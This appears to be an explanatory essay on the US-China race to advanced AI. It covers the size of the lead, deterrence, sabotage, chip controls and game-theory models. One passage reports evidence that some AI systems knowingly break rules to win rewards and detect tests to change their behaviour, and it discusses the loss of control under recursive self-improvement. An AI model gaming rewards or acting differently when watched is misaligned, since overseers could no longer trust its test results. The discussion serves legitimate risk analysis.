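| Month | Leader's ability | Rival's ability | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.2 times |
| 21 | 8 | 4 | 2 times |
| 22.5 | 16 | 5.7 | 2.8 times |
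| 23.25 | 32 | 6.7 | 4.8 times |

The leader's advantage quadruples because each doubling takes less time than the last, even though the rival is always three months behind. If every doubling took 12 months, the advantage would stay at 1.2 times. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how other countries might react to American AI, cites this kind of compounding as one reason the United States might acquire powerful AI well before anyone else.

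Doublings can't get faster forever. They might slow down because the remaining improvements are too hard to find, or because testing them takes more chips than anyone has. The rival reaches the leader's level three months after the leader's progress levels off. The leader therefore has to use its advantage during those months or find a way to hold the rival back.

Even a growing lead in AI might not be large enough to let a state dominate a rival. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates this by numbering the levels of AI capability from 1 upward. There may be no level at which AI lets its owner dominate everyone below it, including a rival just one level down, though supporters of racing seem to imagine one. A state with level 30 AI might easily dominate one with level 15, yet have no decisive advantage over one with level 29. Similarly, a modern air force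 would destroy one from the 1940s but might struggle against one whose aircraft were a year older than its own.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a decisive advantage is less likely than racers assume. In their view, reaching AGI first matters much less than getting many levels ahead, which they think is difficult. Extra compute and data seem to bring diminishing returns, so catching up may be easier than pushing the frontier forward. Followers can also distill the leader's models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't consider their case conclusive, and they accept that AI could overcome these obstacles if it kept discovering more efficient ways to train its successors.

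A lead in AI gives a state a decisive military advantage only if the state still controls its AI. In an intelligence explosion, people would have very little time to check that each new system did what they wanted. Faster progress would widen the state's lead, but it would also make it more likely that no government controlled the AI.

### Turning better AI into military power

The Gulf War is a poor guide to what a state could do with a sudden lead. The coalition had spent years building, testing and training with its stealth aircraft and guided bombs, and it bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before the ground war. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the military analyst Stephen Biddle argued that technology alone could not explain the lopsided result, because Iraqi troops had made serious mistakes that let the coalition exploit its better equipment. The coalition drove Iraq out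 of Kuwait, but Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq for another 12 years.

The early history of the atomic bomb is a closer comparison. The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years, which is longer than the lead Aschenbrenner considers decisive. It did not use this monopoly to force the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe. It had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, and Soviet spies had already passed on much of what American scientists knew. Superintelligence might help a state in many more ways than one new weapon could, but the state would still need time to produce the weapons the AI designed.

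James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, explains why turning a lead in AI into a military advantage takes time in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. If an AI designs an excellent swarm of drones, someone still has to build the factories and get production working, and the armed forces then have to make thousands of decisions about how to use the drones. These decisions involve people who want different things and know things that the AI doesn't. Aschenbrenner expects robots to build more robot factories and remove much of the delay. That could happen eventually, but people would have to build the first factories, and a leader with a three-month advantage might not have time.

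Nuclear weapons are a harder problem for the leading state. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could find the quietest submarines, send millions of mouse-sized drones to sabotage an enemy's nuclear forces, and produce thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. Fearon replies that an attacker would have to destroy virtually every weapon at once or stop virtually all that were left. The defender can make both much harder with decoys, hidden launchers and control systems disconnected from outside networks. It can also choose its movements at random, for example by tossing a coin in private, which no AI can predict. Against a perfect missile shield, it could try to smuggle a bomb into the attacker's country.

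An attacker trying to destroy all of a country's nuclear weapons would need a near-perfect success rate. Suppose the country keeps 200 weapons in 200 separate places. If the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, and the chances are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one survives. At 99.9%, there is still an 18% chance. The chances wouldn't be independent in practice, since one software error could ruin the whole attack. The attacker also couldn't rehearse under real conditions, so Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent AI could give the attacker's leaders a reliable estimate of the odds.

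Fearon uses North Korea as an example. Its population is 7% of America's and its economy is tiny by comparison, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion far too dangerous. In the same way, the runaway economic growth that some people expect from AGI would not enable the United States to conquer China.

This argument is more convincing about invasion than about lesser forms of pressure. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so the state leading in AI might still dominate many of the others. Even a nuclear-armed government might make minor concessions rather than threaten nuclear war each time a rival shut down its ports or banks. Fearon accepts that AI could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He also thinks a state could gain a lot, at least briefly, if it could block its enemy's military communications while protecting its own. He has no answer to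 the possibility that AI could control the minds of a country's leaders, though he considers it fanciful.

### Stealing or sabotaging the leader's AI

A rival doesn't have to match the leader's research if it can copy the leader's model, which is a set of computer files. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, of which only the highest would reliably stop a top-priority attack by a well-funded state. They put AI companies at level 2 or 3 and doubt that quick fixes could raise them to level 4 or 5 within a few months. A thief would still need chips to run the model and people able to improve it, but could skip most of the work of catching up.

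Aschenbrenner agrees that American laboratories are easy to steal from, writing in 2024 that their poor security made it "essentially trivial" for China to infiltrate them. He proposes tightening their security so that the United States keeps its lead. AI could help defend them, but it also helps attackers, and nobody knows which side will benefit more.

A state that can't steal the leading model might try to sabotage it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to do this, and in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they propose using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang left the data company Scale AI a few months after the paper was published to lead Meta's work on superintelligence. They call their proposal mutually assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutually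 assured destruction.

Under MAIM, a state that tried to build superintelligence alone would expect its rivals to interfere. They might begin by secretly corrupting its training runs, then attack its computers openly and, as a last resort, bomb its data centers. That expectation would deter every state from trying. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that, besides deterrence, the plan includes keeping dangerous AI away from rogue actors and using AI to make the United States more competitive.

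Sabotage by computer has some precedent. Around 2010 the Stuxnet worm, reportedly created by the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. The attack delayed Iran's nuclear program but did not end it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think MAIM deserves further study because it could buy time for safety research, but they expect any pause to be temporary. As algorithms and chips improve, developers will be able to train dangerous models without the enormous data centers that make good targets today. MAIM also relies on every important government understanding it. Leaders who thought superintelligence was a fantasy wouldn't take the threats seriously, and might keep developing AI until somebody attacked them.

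The most worrying case is one in which data centers become secure against computer attacks, so that a rival could attack them only with missiles. It might fire them at a data center that it wrongly believed was training the world's most advanced model. Better security would therefore make a decisive lead more plausible and a rival's remaining options more dangerous. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, points out that threats of retaliation may not prevent secret sabotage because it is hard to trace.

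### Does a small chance of domination justify haste?

Supporters of racing can accept many of these doubts, even think a decisive advantage unlikely, and still want to hurry. If losing meant permanent rule by a hostile dictatorship, even a modest chance of that outcome might justify enormous effort, just as people insure their homes against fires they don't expect. Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator with superintelligence and an obedient robot police force would be permanently safe from coups and rebellions.

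He also argues that a lead makes AI safer. A country two years ahead could spend six months checking its systems at the critical moment, while a country two months ahead could not risk slowing down. He has little faith in a treaty, because any government that understood the danger would also see how much it could gain by cheating.

An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says the United States and China could end up in a "suicide region", where both know advanced AI is unsafe but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. Racing would put everyone at risk of extinction, including the country that loses and gets none of the benefits. This reasoning assumes that the first mover would gain an almost unlimited advantage, which is doubtful if rivals can steal its models and keep their nuclear weapons.

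Racing to build superintelligence can make the United States less safe even if it lowers the risk of Chinese domination. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the first state with superintelligence could dominate the rest, and that racing reduces China's chance of being first from 50% to 20%. Racing then cuts the risk of Chinese domination from 5% to 2%. If nuclear war and losing control of AI are each as bad as Chinese domination, racing leaves the United States worse off when it adds more than three percentage points to the combined risk of those two outcomes.

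If there were an 80% chance that the winner could dominate, the same race could add as much as 24 percentage points of other risk and still be worthwhile. A modest chance of domination can therefore justify some haste only if haste adds very little danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the possibility that human extinction would be worse than a rival's victory, which would further weaken the case for racing.

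### What racing itself puts at risk

In their October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues argue that a race is dangerous because a country could lose, the race could start a war, or people could lose control of the AI. Two of the three authors also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the papers are not independent. The newer one pays more attention to how governments behave.

An AI race can have at most one winner, and it might not be the United States. If China races harder because the United States is rushing, the United States could bring about the contest it is afraid of losing. Even an American victory might not protect Americans' freedom, because a monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home.

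Racing could lead to war by speeding up military decisions. Governments might let AI help decide when to launch nuclear weapons, especially if they feared losing their arsenal in a surprise attack. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system, which partly automated retaliation, is a precedent. AI is also much harder to count than missiles, so two governments could each believe they were stronger. One could also enter a crisis without knowing its rival had already broken into its military computers.

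It's uncertain whether a state would attack just to stop a rival's AI program. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that adversaries might accept a risk of nuclear war to avoid losing their sovereignty. Rendall and colleagues have doubts, because politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and because a nuclear-armed country is a frightening target. History gives those doubts some support, since the Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered attacking China's nuclear program before its first test in 1964 but never did.

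On the other hand, the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be most likely if a rival could see that the leader's AI was rapidly improving itself. A decisive advantage is also most plausible in that situation, so the leader might be attacked before it could use its lead. Aschenbrenner's plan and Amodei's entente both depend on adversaries giving in when they see they are falling behind, but some might fight instead.

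In Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more open AI race could make war less likely, because she thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how capable anyone's AI is. This could be true if the race stayed open, but competitors have good reasons to hide their best work. A secret race would leave governments with that same uncertainty and less time to deal with it.

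The risk of losing control comes from AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Rendall and colleagues cite evidence that some systems already knowingly break rules to get a reward, and that some can detect when people are testing them and change their behavior. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI systems would emerge by 2043. This result does not show how dangerous those systems would be, but it makes the risk hard to dismiss.

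Racing leaves less time to find these problems. If it doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it. Safety researchers do need frontier models, as Anthropic argues, and the models can help with the research, but a slower developer would get the same models and have longer to learn from each. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that many safety tests are useful only if the developer is prepared to stop when a model fails.

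Anthropic has described a similar danger in fully recursive self-improvement. Rare faults could carry over from one generation of AI to the next, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Aschenbrenner would answer that this danger is why the United States needs a long lead. But a lead makes AI safer only if the leader gives up some of it by slowing down. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, and a government that had raced because it feared even a small chance of defeat would find it hard to stop while its rival continued.

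A country can share some safety technology with a rival without weakening itself. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest doing the same with methods for keeping AI under control, since no country gains if its rival's superintelligence escapes. It may be hard to share these methods without also helping the rival's military, because a technique that makes AI follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army.

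## How close is China, is it racing toward the same goal, and who gains from saying so?

The best Chinese AI models are probably a few months behind the best American ones. Estimates range from about two to ten months because researchers test different skills and start counting from different dates. A lead this short makes it easy to argue that slowing down is too risky for America, but that argument assumes China is heading for the same goal.

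### Measuring the lead

The estimate of about three months comes from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so the best open-weight model is a convenient stand-in for China. Raschka takes that model's score on a combined set of tests and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high. Claude Fable 5.1 had matched Kimi K3.1 Pro's score 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4, 2026. By December 3 the lag was 93 days, although neither model had changed.

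The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. If the next one came 100 days after Kimi, the lag would reach 164 days and then drop. According to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot had been selling access to the model since October 23. Counting from that date shortens the lag to 52 days. Epoch AI reduces this noise by averaging, and finds that open-weight models have been about four months behind since January 2026.

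In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index was GLM-5.3, from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). The best closed models scored 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests, and the comparison predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

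Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested Kimi on simulated computer networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the Chinese model did about as well as an Anthropic model from June. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI thinks the gap has stayed about the same since then.

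The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, runs the American government's tests. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the Chinese model and ran it on its own servers. It compared GLM-5.2 with versions of American models that lacked their outer safeguards, so that refusals wouldn't lower their scores as much. It placed all the models on a scale where 400 points means ten times better odds of solving a task. If one model has an even chance, a model 400 points higher succeeds ten times out of 11.

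| Chinese model | Skill and tester | American model it roughly matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | General, CAISI | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Cybersecurity, CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 (as of October 2026) | Cybersecurity, Epoch AI | Between GPT-5.4 (March 2026) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | Cybersecurity, AISI | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 5 months |
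| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | General, Raschka | Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 2 months at release, 3 by December |

A lead of a few months can look tiny or enormous when it is reported in test scores instead of time. All good models get nearly full marks on easy tests, but a few months of progress can double a score on hard ones. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published in July by the American and British testers, found a much larger gap. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

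### What the tests miss

Public tests probably overstate how capable Chinese models are. Developers can train for a public test, sometimes by accident when the answers end up in their training data. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one set of competition mathematics problems, close to the 99.5% scored by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. But on PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%. Z.ai had placed its model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI ran its own uncontaminated software test and found the model significantly below the older Opus 4.6.

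*How far behind are open models?*, a post on the LessWrong forum, used 17 tests and found that open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

None of these comparisons includes models that companies have built but not released. The real gap is the public gap plus the time American companies keep their best models private, minus the time Chinese companies keep theirs private. If the public gap is three months, and an American company uses a model internally for four months before release while its Chinese rival waits one, the real gap is six months. If the Chinese company waited longer than the American one, the real gap would be shorter than the public one.

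Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy post about how competition with China might look in two years, reports that Chinese developers seem to be increasingly keeping their best models to themselves instead of releasing them openly. If so, open-weight models will become a worse guide to what China can do.

Tests of ability also don't measure how many copies of a model a country can run. If two countries have equally good models but one has enough chips to run five times as many copies, the other would have fewer AI agents looking for software flaws, running experiments or working in its companies.

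### The DeepSeek shock

In January 2025, many Americans first noticed how small the lead over China was. On January 20, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that worked through problems step by step before answering and came close to OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run for V3, the model underlying R1, cost only about $5.6 million. That figure excluded salaries, earlier experiments and the cost of buying the chips, but it alarmed investors who had assumed that AI would need ever more chips. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value on January 27.

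By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind the frontier, further than Meta's Llama 3.1, which had been 71 days behind the previous summer. (In the LessWrong post, by contrast, the gap is smallest around the time of R1.) But unlike the American Llama, R1 came from a country that the United States had been trying to deprive of advanced chips for more than two years.

People drew opposite lessons from R1. President Trump had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI the day the model came out, and David Sacks said R1 proved Trump right, because the order had "hamstrung" American companies with no regard for whether China would do the same. Dario Amodei argued that DeepSeek's low costs were roughly in line with the usual yearly fall in the price of AI, and that the United States should tighten its chip controls. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay by a critic of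 those controls, treats DeepSeek's success as a sign that they don't work. R1 was good evidence that the American lead was short, but it didn't show why the lead was short or what Washington should do about it.

### Copying American models

Anthropic blames distillation for part of China's success. A developer that wants to distill a rival's model sends it a huge number of questions and tasks, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This is much cheaper than paying experts to write good answers or letting a model find them by trial and error. Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this. It also cites a former researcher at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, who called distillation a shortcut that lets Chinese companies avoid building their own supply of training data.

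Distillation has limits. The new model learns mainly about the questions its developer thought to ask, and it is unlikely to surpass the model it imitates through imitation alone. Training on the answers also requires chips. According to Brookings, distillation only partly explains China's progress, because Chinese laboratories publish technical reports describing genuine innovations that American AI leaders recognize.

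American companies strengthened their defenses against distillation in the summer and autumn of 2026, and Chinese developers then went about two months without a major flagship release. 佘 (2026) writes in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a column on the Chinese news site ifeng, that many people took this gap as confirmation that Chinese models had depended on copying. Kimi K3.1 Pro was then released and ranked fourth in the world on Artificial Analysis's index. 佘 calls it the most direct counterexample to the idea that Chinese models owe everything to distillation. Moonshot had already attributed K3's jump in performance to its own design.

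K3.1 Pro makes the extreme version of the accusation hard to believe. Copying may still have been important, since Moonshot could have collected answers before the defenses improved or found ways around them.

If Chinese developers do rely on distillation, racing gives the United States less than it seems to. Suppose they need four months to copy each new American model. They will be four months behind whether American companies release a better model every three months or every nine. Faster releases would make that lead more valuable, but only better defenses against copying would lengthen it.

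### Chips and loopholes

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022, and Chinese factories have not made up for the lost supply. An analysis that Anthropic cites projects that Huawei's chips will provide 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Executives at leading Chinese laboratories say a shortage of compute is holding them back.

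But Chinese companies still get American chips. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centers. Renting chips abroad was legal at the time because the controls covered chip sales but not remote use. The November 2026 rules on overseas data centers are meant to close that route.

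Anthropic predicts that the United States could have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it stopped both chip evasion and distillation. That is four to eight times Raschka's figure, and Anthropic gives no calculation for its prediction.

Scarcity has also pushed Chinese developers to use their chips more efficiently. One method is to store the numbers inside a model less precisely, which can halve the memory it needs with little loss of quality. Anthropic replies that finding such methods also takes compute, because researchers have to run many experiments, so the country with more chips should be better at finding them.

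We can't judge from the short lead whether the controls work, because nobody knows how close China would be without them. They have probably slowed Chinese developers, who have little reason to claim a false shortage that would make them look weak to investors, but those developers are clearly still following closely. The controls have also been costly. The Cairo Review puts the disruption to the chip industry at hundreds of billions of dollars and notes that China retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals.

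Like Aschenbrenner, Anthropic argues that a longer lead would be safer. It expects a close race to make governments in both countries reluctant to regulate AI companies. This is plausible, but the pressure depends on how close executives and officials think the race is, so exaggerating China's progress could lead them to take the same shortcuts as a close race would.

### What is China trying to build?

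China's government wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, but its plans are mostly about using AI. Its most detailed national strategy, the AI+ Initiative of August 2025, aims to spread AI through industry, science, health care and public services, with AI agents and AI-equipped devices in use across more than 70% of the economy's key areas by 2027. Transformer reports that the initiative doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". This is a weak commitment, and the Chinese term for AGI more strongly suggests a technology with many uses than a machine that surpasses people.

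The Chinese government's actions fit its plans. It has not gathered the country's scarce chips into one project, which a state-led attempt at AGI would probably require. It has also limited imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, which would be an odd choice if its leaders believed that a few months' delay could cost them their independence. Its priorities include factories, cars and robots, where China already has strong manufacturers, and it hopes AI will help with a slowing economy and an aging population.

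Some Chinese scientists also doubt the American route to AGI. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, argues that a true AGI must have a body. People who share that view see robotics as part of AGI research, so China's spending on robots doesn't necessarily mean it has chosen a different goal.

Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has long described AGI as the company's purpose, and the leaders of Zhipu, now called Z.ai, have said they want to build it too. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI would be only a beginning and the final goal was superintelligence. But these companies have much less money to spend than American developers. CAISI reports that Z.ai's revenue for 2025 was $105 million. Anthropic took in more than that on an average day in the third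 quarter of 2026.

There is good evidence that some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, but little public evidence that the Chinese state is racing to get there first. Ambitious Chinese companies are enough of a threat to an American company worried about losing customers, but the fear that China will gain a decisive military advantage depends much more on what the state does.

If China's leaders came to believe in superintelligence, they could order the country's several capable AI developers to pool their chips. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, who argue in The Wire China that China isn't racing, acknowledge that most of the government's influential advisers see today's methods as a promising step toward AGI but probably not enough to reach it, and more progress might persuade those advisers.

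Sources also disagree about how closely Chinese AI companies work with the military. The Cairo Review describes the leading developers as civilian companies with little or no connection to the armed forces. Anthropic says the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Both could be true, since an army can download an open-weight model without its developer's help.

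### American motives, seen from China

Some Chinese commentators doubt the motives behind American calls to slow down. In September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, while the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said America could not pause without losing its edge to China. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that experts interviewed by the state-run Global Times thought the two men wanted the same thing. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said American companies were nervous about Chinese progress and wanted everyone else to slow down while they kept going. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the safety warnings a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead.

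A state newspaper chooses which experts to quote, so this is better evidence of the message Beijing wants to send than of what Chinese researchers believe. Still, the suspicion has some basis, because Amodei's proposal also called for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, both of which would slow China in particular.

American talk of a race can make it harder for people in China to push for caution. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by saying the United States is in a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting there said this line made it very hard to argue for safety measures in China. Officials in each country can then justify moving quickly by pointing to how quickly the other is moving.

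### Who uses the China argument?

American technology companies have invoked China when asking for public money, looser rules and military contracts. In an early example from 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer describes. An official who looked into the claim concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". China had published its national AI plan that year, but no evidence of such a project has become public. In 2015, Altman had compared his own proposal to the Manhattan Project, with Google as the rival.

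OpenAI made a broader version of the argument in March 2025, when the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. Its submission mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every policy proposal. OpenAI wanted faster construction of data centers, more government use of AI, relief from state regulation, and the right to train models on copyrighted material. Competition with China is a fairly direct reason to build data centers, which determine how much compute a country has, but a weaker reason to loosen copyright rules. Chinese developers may well ignore American copyright law, but the government could also help American developers by making books and articles easier to license, which would cost OpenAI more than the right it requested.

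Opponents of regulation also warned about China when they fought SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers to test their most powerful models for severe dangers. Andreessen Horowitz funded a website, stopsb1047.com, which said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. His main stated objection was that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not people used them in risky settings, so it's unclear how much the warnings about China mattered.

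The industry has since put much larger sums into elections. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates). It raised more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta set up two super PACs and also funds the American Edge Project, whose advertisements warned about China while its head campaigned against state AI laws.

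Defense contractors and investors also benefit. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America had to win "the AI War". Scale AI had a $249 million military contract. Leopold Aschenbrenner started a fund soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*. The fund grew to more than $1.5 billion and invested mainly in energy, chip and data center companies that would profit from the build-out he had called for.

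### Can an interested claim still be true?

If a company profits from a claim, that is a reason to check it, but it doesn't make the claim false. The claim that China is close is well supported, because government testers in two countries and independent researchers all find a gap of months. The claim that Beijing is racing to AGI has much weaker support. Even if both were true, someone would still have to show that a particular law would make America lose its lead.

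Regulation can shrink the American lead by only a small amount. If a safety test delayed every American model by ten days, a 93-day lead would fall to 83 days and stay there, as long as research continued during the tests. Chinese developers who distill American models would also have to wait ten days longer to start copying, so the lead might hardly shrink at all. A law that took chips or researchers away from development could reduce the lead more, and opponents of regulation would have a better case against it.

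Some people who warn about China also want stricter rules for themselves. Elon Musk supported SB 1047 even though he owned xAI, and Anthropic said after amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI regulation. This makes it hard to dismiss the company's fear of China as an excuse to avoid oversight. But rules can favor incumbents, and chip controls don't restrict Anthropic itself.

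In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei warned that a race between the United States and China could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". He now leads one of the companies most determined that America should win. Chinese developers were much less of a threat in 2017, and someone who dislikes a race may still prefer winning it to losing, so his change of position may not be the contradiction that the Cairo Review presents it as. His warning is no less relevant now that the race is closer.

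### The missile gap and the German bomb

Critics of the idea that the United States and China are racing to build advanced AI sometimes compare it to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American officials and journalists warned that the Soviets would soon have hundreds more long-range missiles than the United States. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, made some of the highest estimates, and John F. Kennedy used the issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. Satellite photographs later showed that there were few launch sites. By September 1961, American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, and the true number ready for use was probably four. The United States was ahead, but it still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

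The resemblance is clearest where information is poor. Nobody outside China knows what its companies have not released or what its leaders might decide next year, so people with something to sell can offer guesses instead. Rivals may exaggerate too, as Nikita Khrushchev did when he boasted about Soviet missile production and Z.ai did when it overstated how well its model could program.

But Americans in 1959 couldn't get a Soviet missile to test, while CAISI can download and test GLM-5.2, and has found it capable. Officials in the 1950s also wrongly claimed that America was falling behind. Most people giving warnings today correctly say that America is ahead, and disagree only about how long its lead will last.

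The fear of a German atomic bomb is a better comparison for the companies' thinking, because it shows how a reasonable fear can start a project that continues after the fear has gone. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a powerful bomb might be possible and that Germany could be working on one. Many of the scientists who joined the Manhattan Project, which built the American bomb, were refugees from Hitler. They could not know that the German army would decide in 1942 that a bomb was too far off to justify a huge industrial effort.

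In late 1944, an Allied intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near building an atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project soon afterward because his reason for joining was gone, but almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and three months later the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan.

China's position today is different from Germany's during the Second World War. German scientists never got a reactor working, while Chinese companies release models that come within months of the best in the world. The United States is also not at war with China, as it was with Germany for most of the Manhattan Project. AI has so many civilian uses that neither country would abandon it because the other had no plan to build superintelligence. The Strasbourg papers could rule out a German bomb because Germany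 had neither the time nor the factories left to catch up. Similar papers from Beijing would be much less conclusive, since China already has the companies and could start a large AGI project later.

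## Why would a developer speed up when it would rather not?

Some leaders of the AI race say they would like it to go more slowly. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be "better for the world", but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses this exchange to introduce a model in which each company would stop only if the other did.

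An executive who offers to pause if everyone else does gives up nothing as long as somebody is sure to refuse, so the offer doesn't prove sincerity. But a developer can make that offer sincerely and still race. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain why.

### A race between two countries

Abraham and colleagues reduce the race to a single choice by two countries. Each decides, without knowing the other's decision, whether to develop AGI carefully or to accelerate by spending less effort on reducing risk. Exactly one of them gets AGI first. Four numbers determine what each can expect:

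- A is the value of AGI to the country that gets it first.
- B is its value to the other country, which can still use the technology later.
- x is the chance that a careful country comes first when its rival accelerates. It is less than one half.
- c is the cost to both countries if either accelerates, for example from an accident, misuse or a war.

If both countries are careful, each has an even chance of coming first and expects 0.5A + 0.5B. If both accelerate, the odds are the same but each expects c less. If only one accelerates, that country expects (1 − x)A + xB − c and the careful one expects xA + (1 − x)B − c.

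Suppose a country believes its rival will be careful. Accelerating raises the country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, an increase of 0.5 − x. Coming first is worth A − B more than coming second, so by accelerating the country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average and loses c. It should accelerate if the gain is larger than c.

If the developer believes its rival will accelerate, then both countries will bear the cost c whatever it does. Accelerating still raises its chance of coming first from x to 0.5, which is worth the same (0.5 − x)(A − B), but now adds no cost. It should therefore accelerate however large c is.

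For example, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.3. The gain from accelerating is 0.2 × 80, or 16.

| What the countries do | Expected value if c = 10 | Expected value if c = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates | 66 for that country, 34 for the other | 51 for that country, 19 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 35 each |

When c is 10, a country does better by accelerating whether its rival is careful (66 instead of 60) or accelerates (50 instead of 34). Both countries therefore accelerate and get 50, although each would have got 60 if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. A promise to be careful doesn't help, because each country would gain by breaking it.

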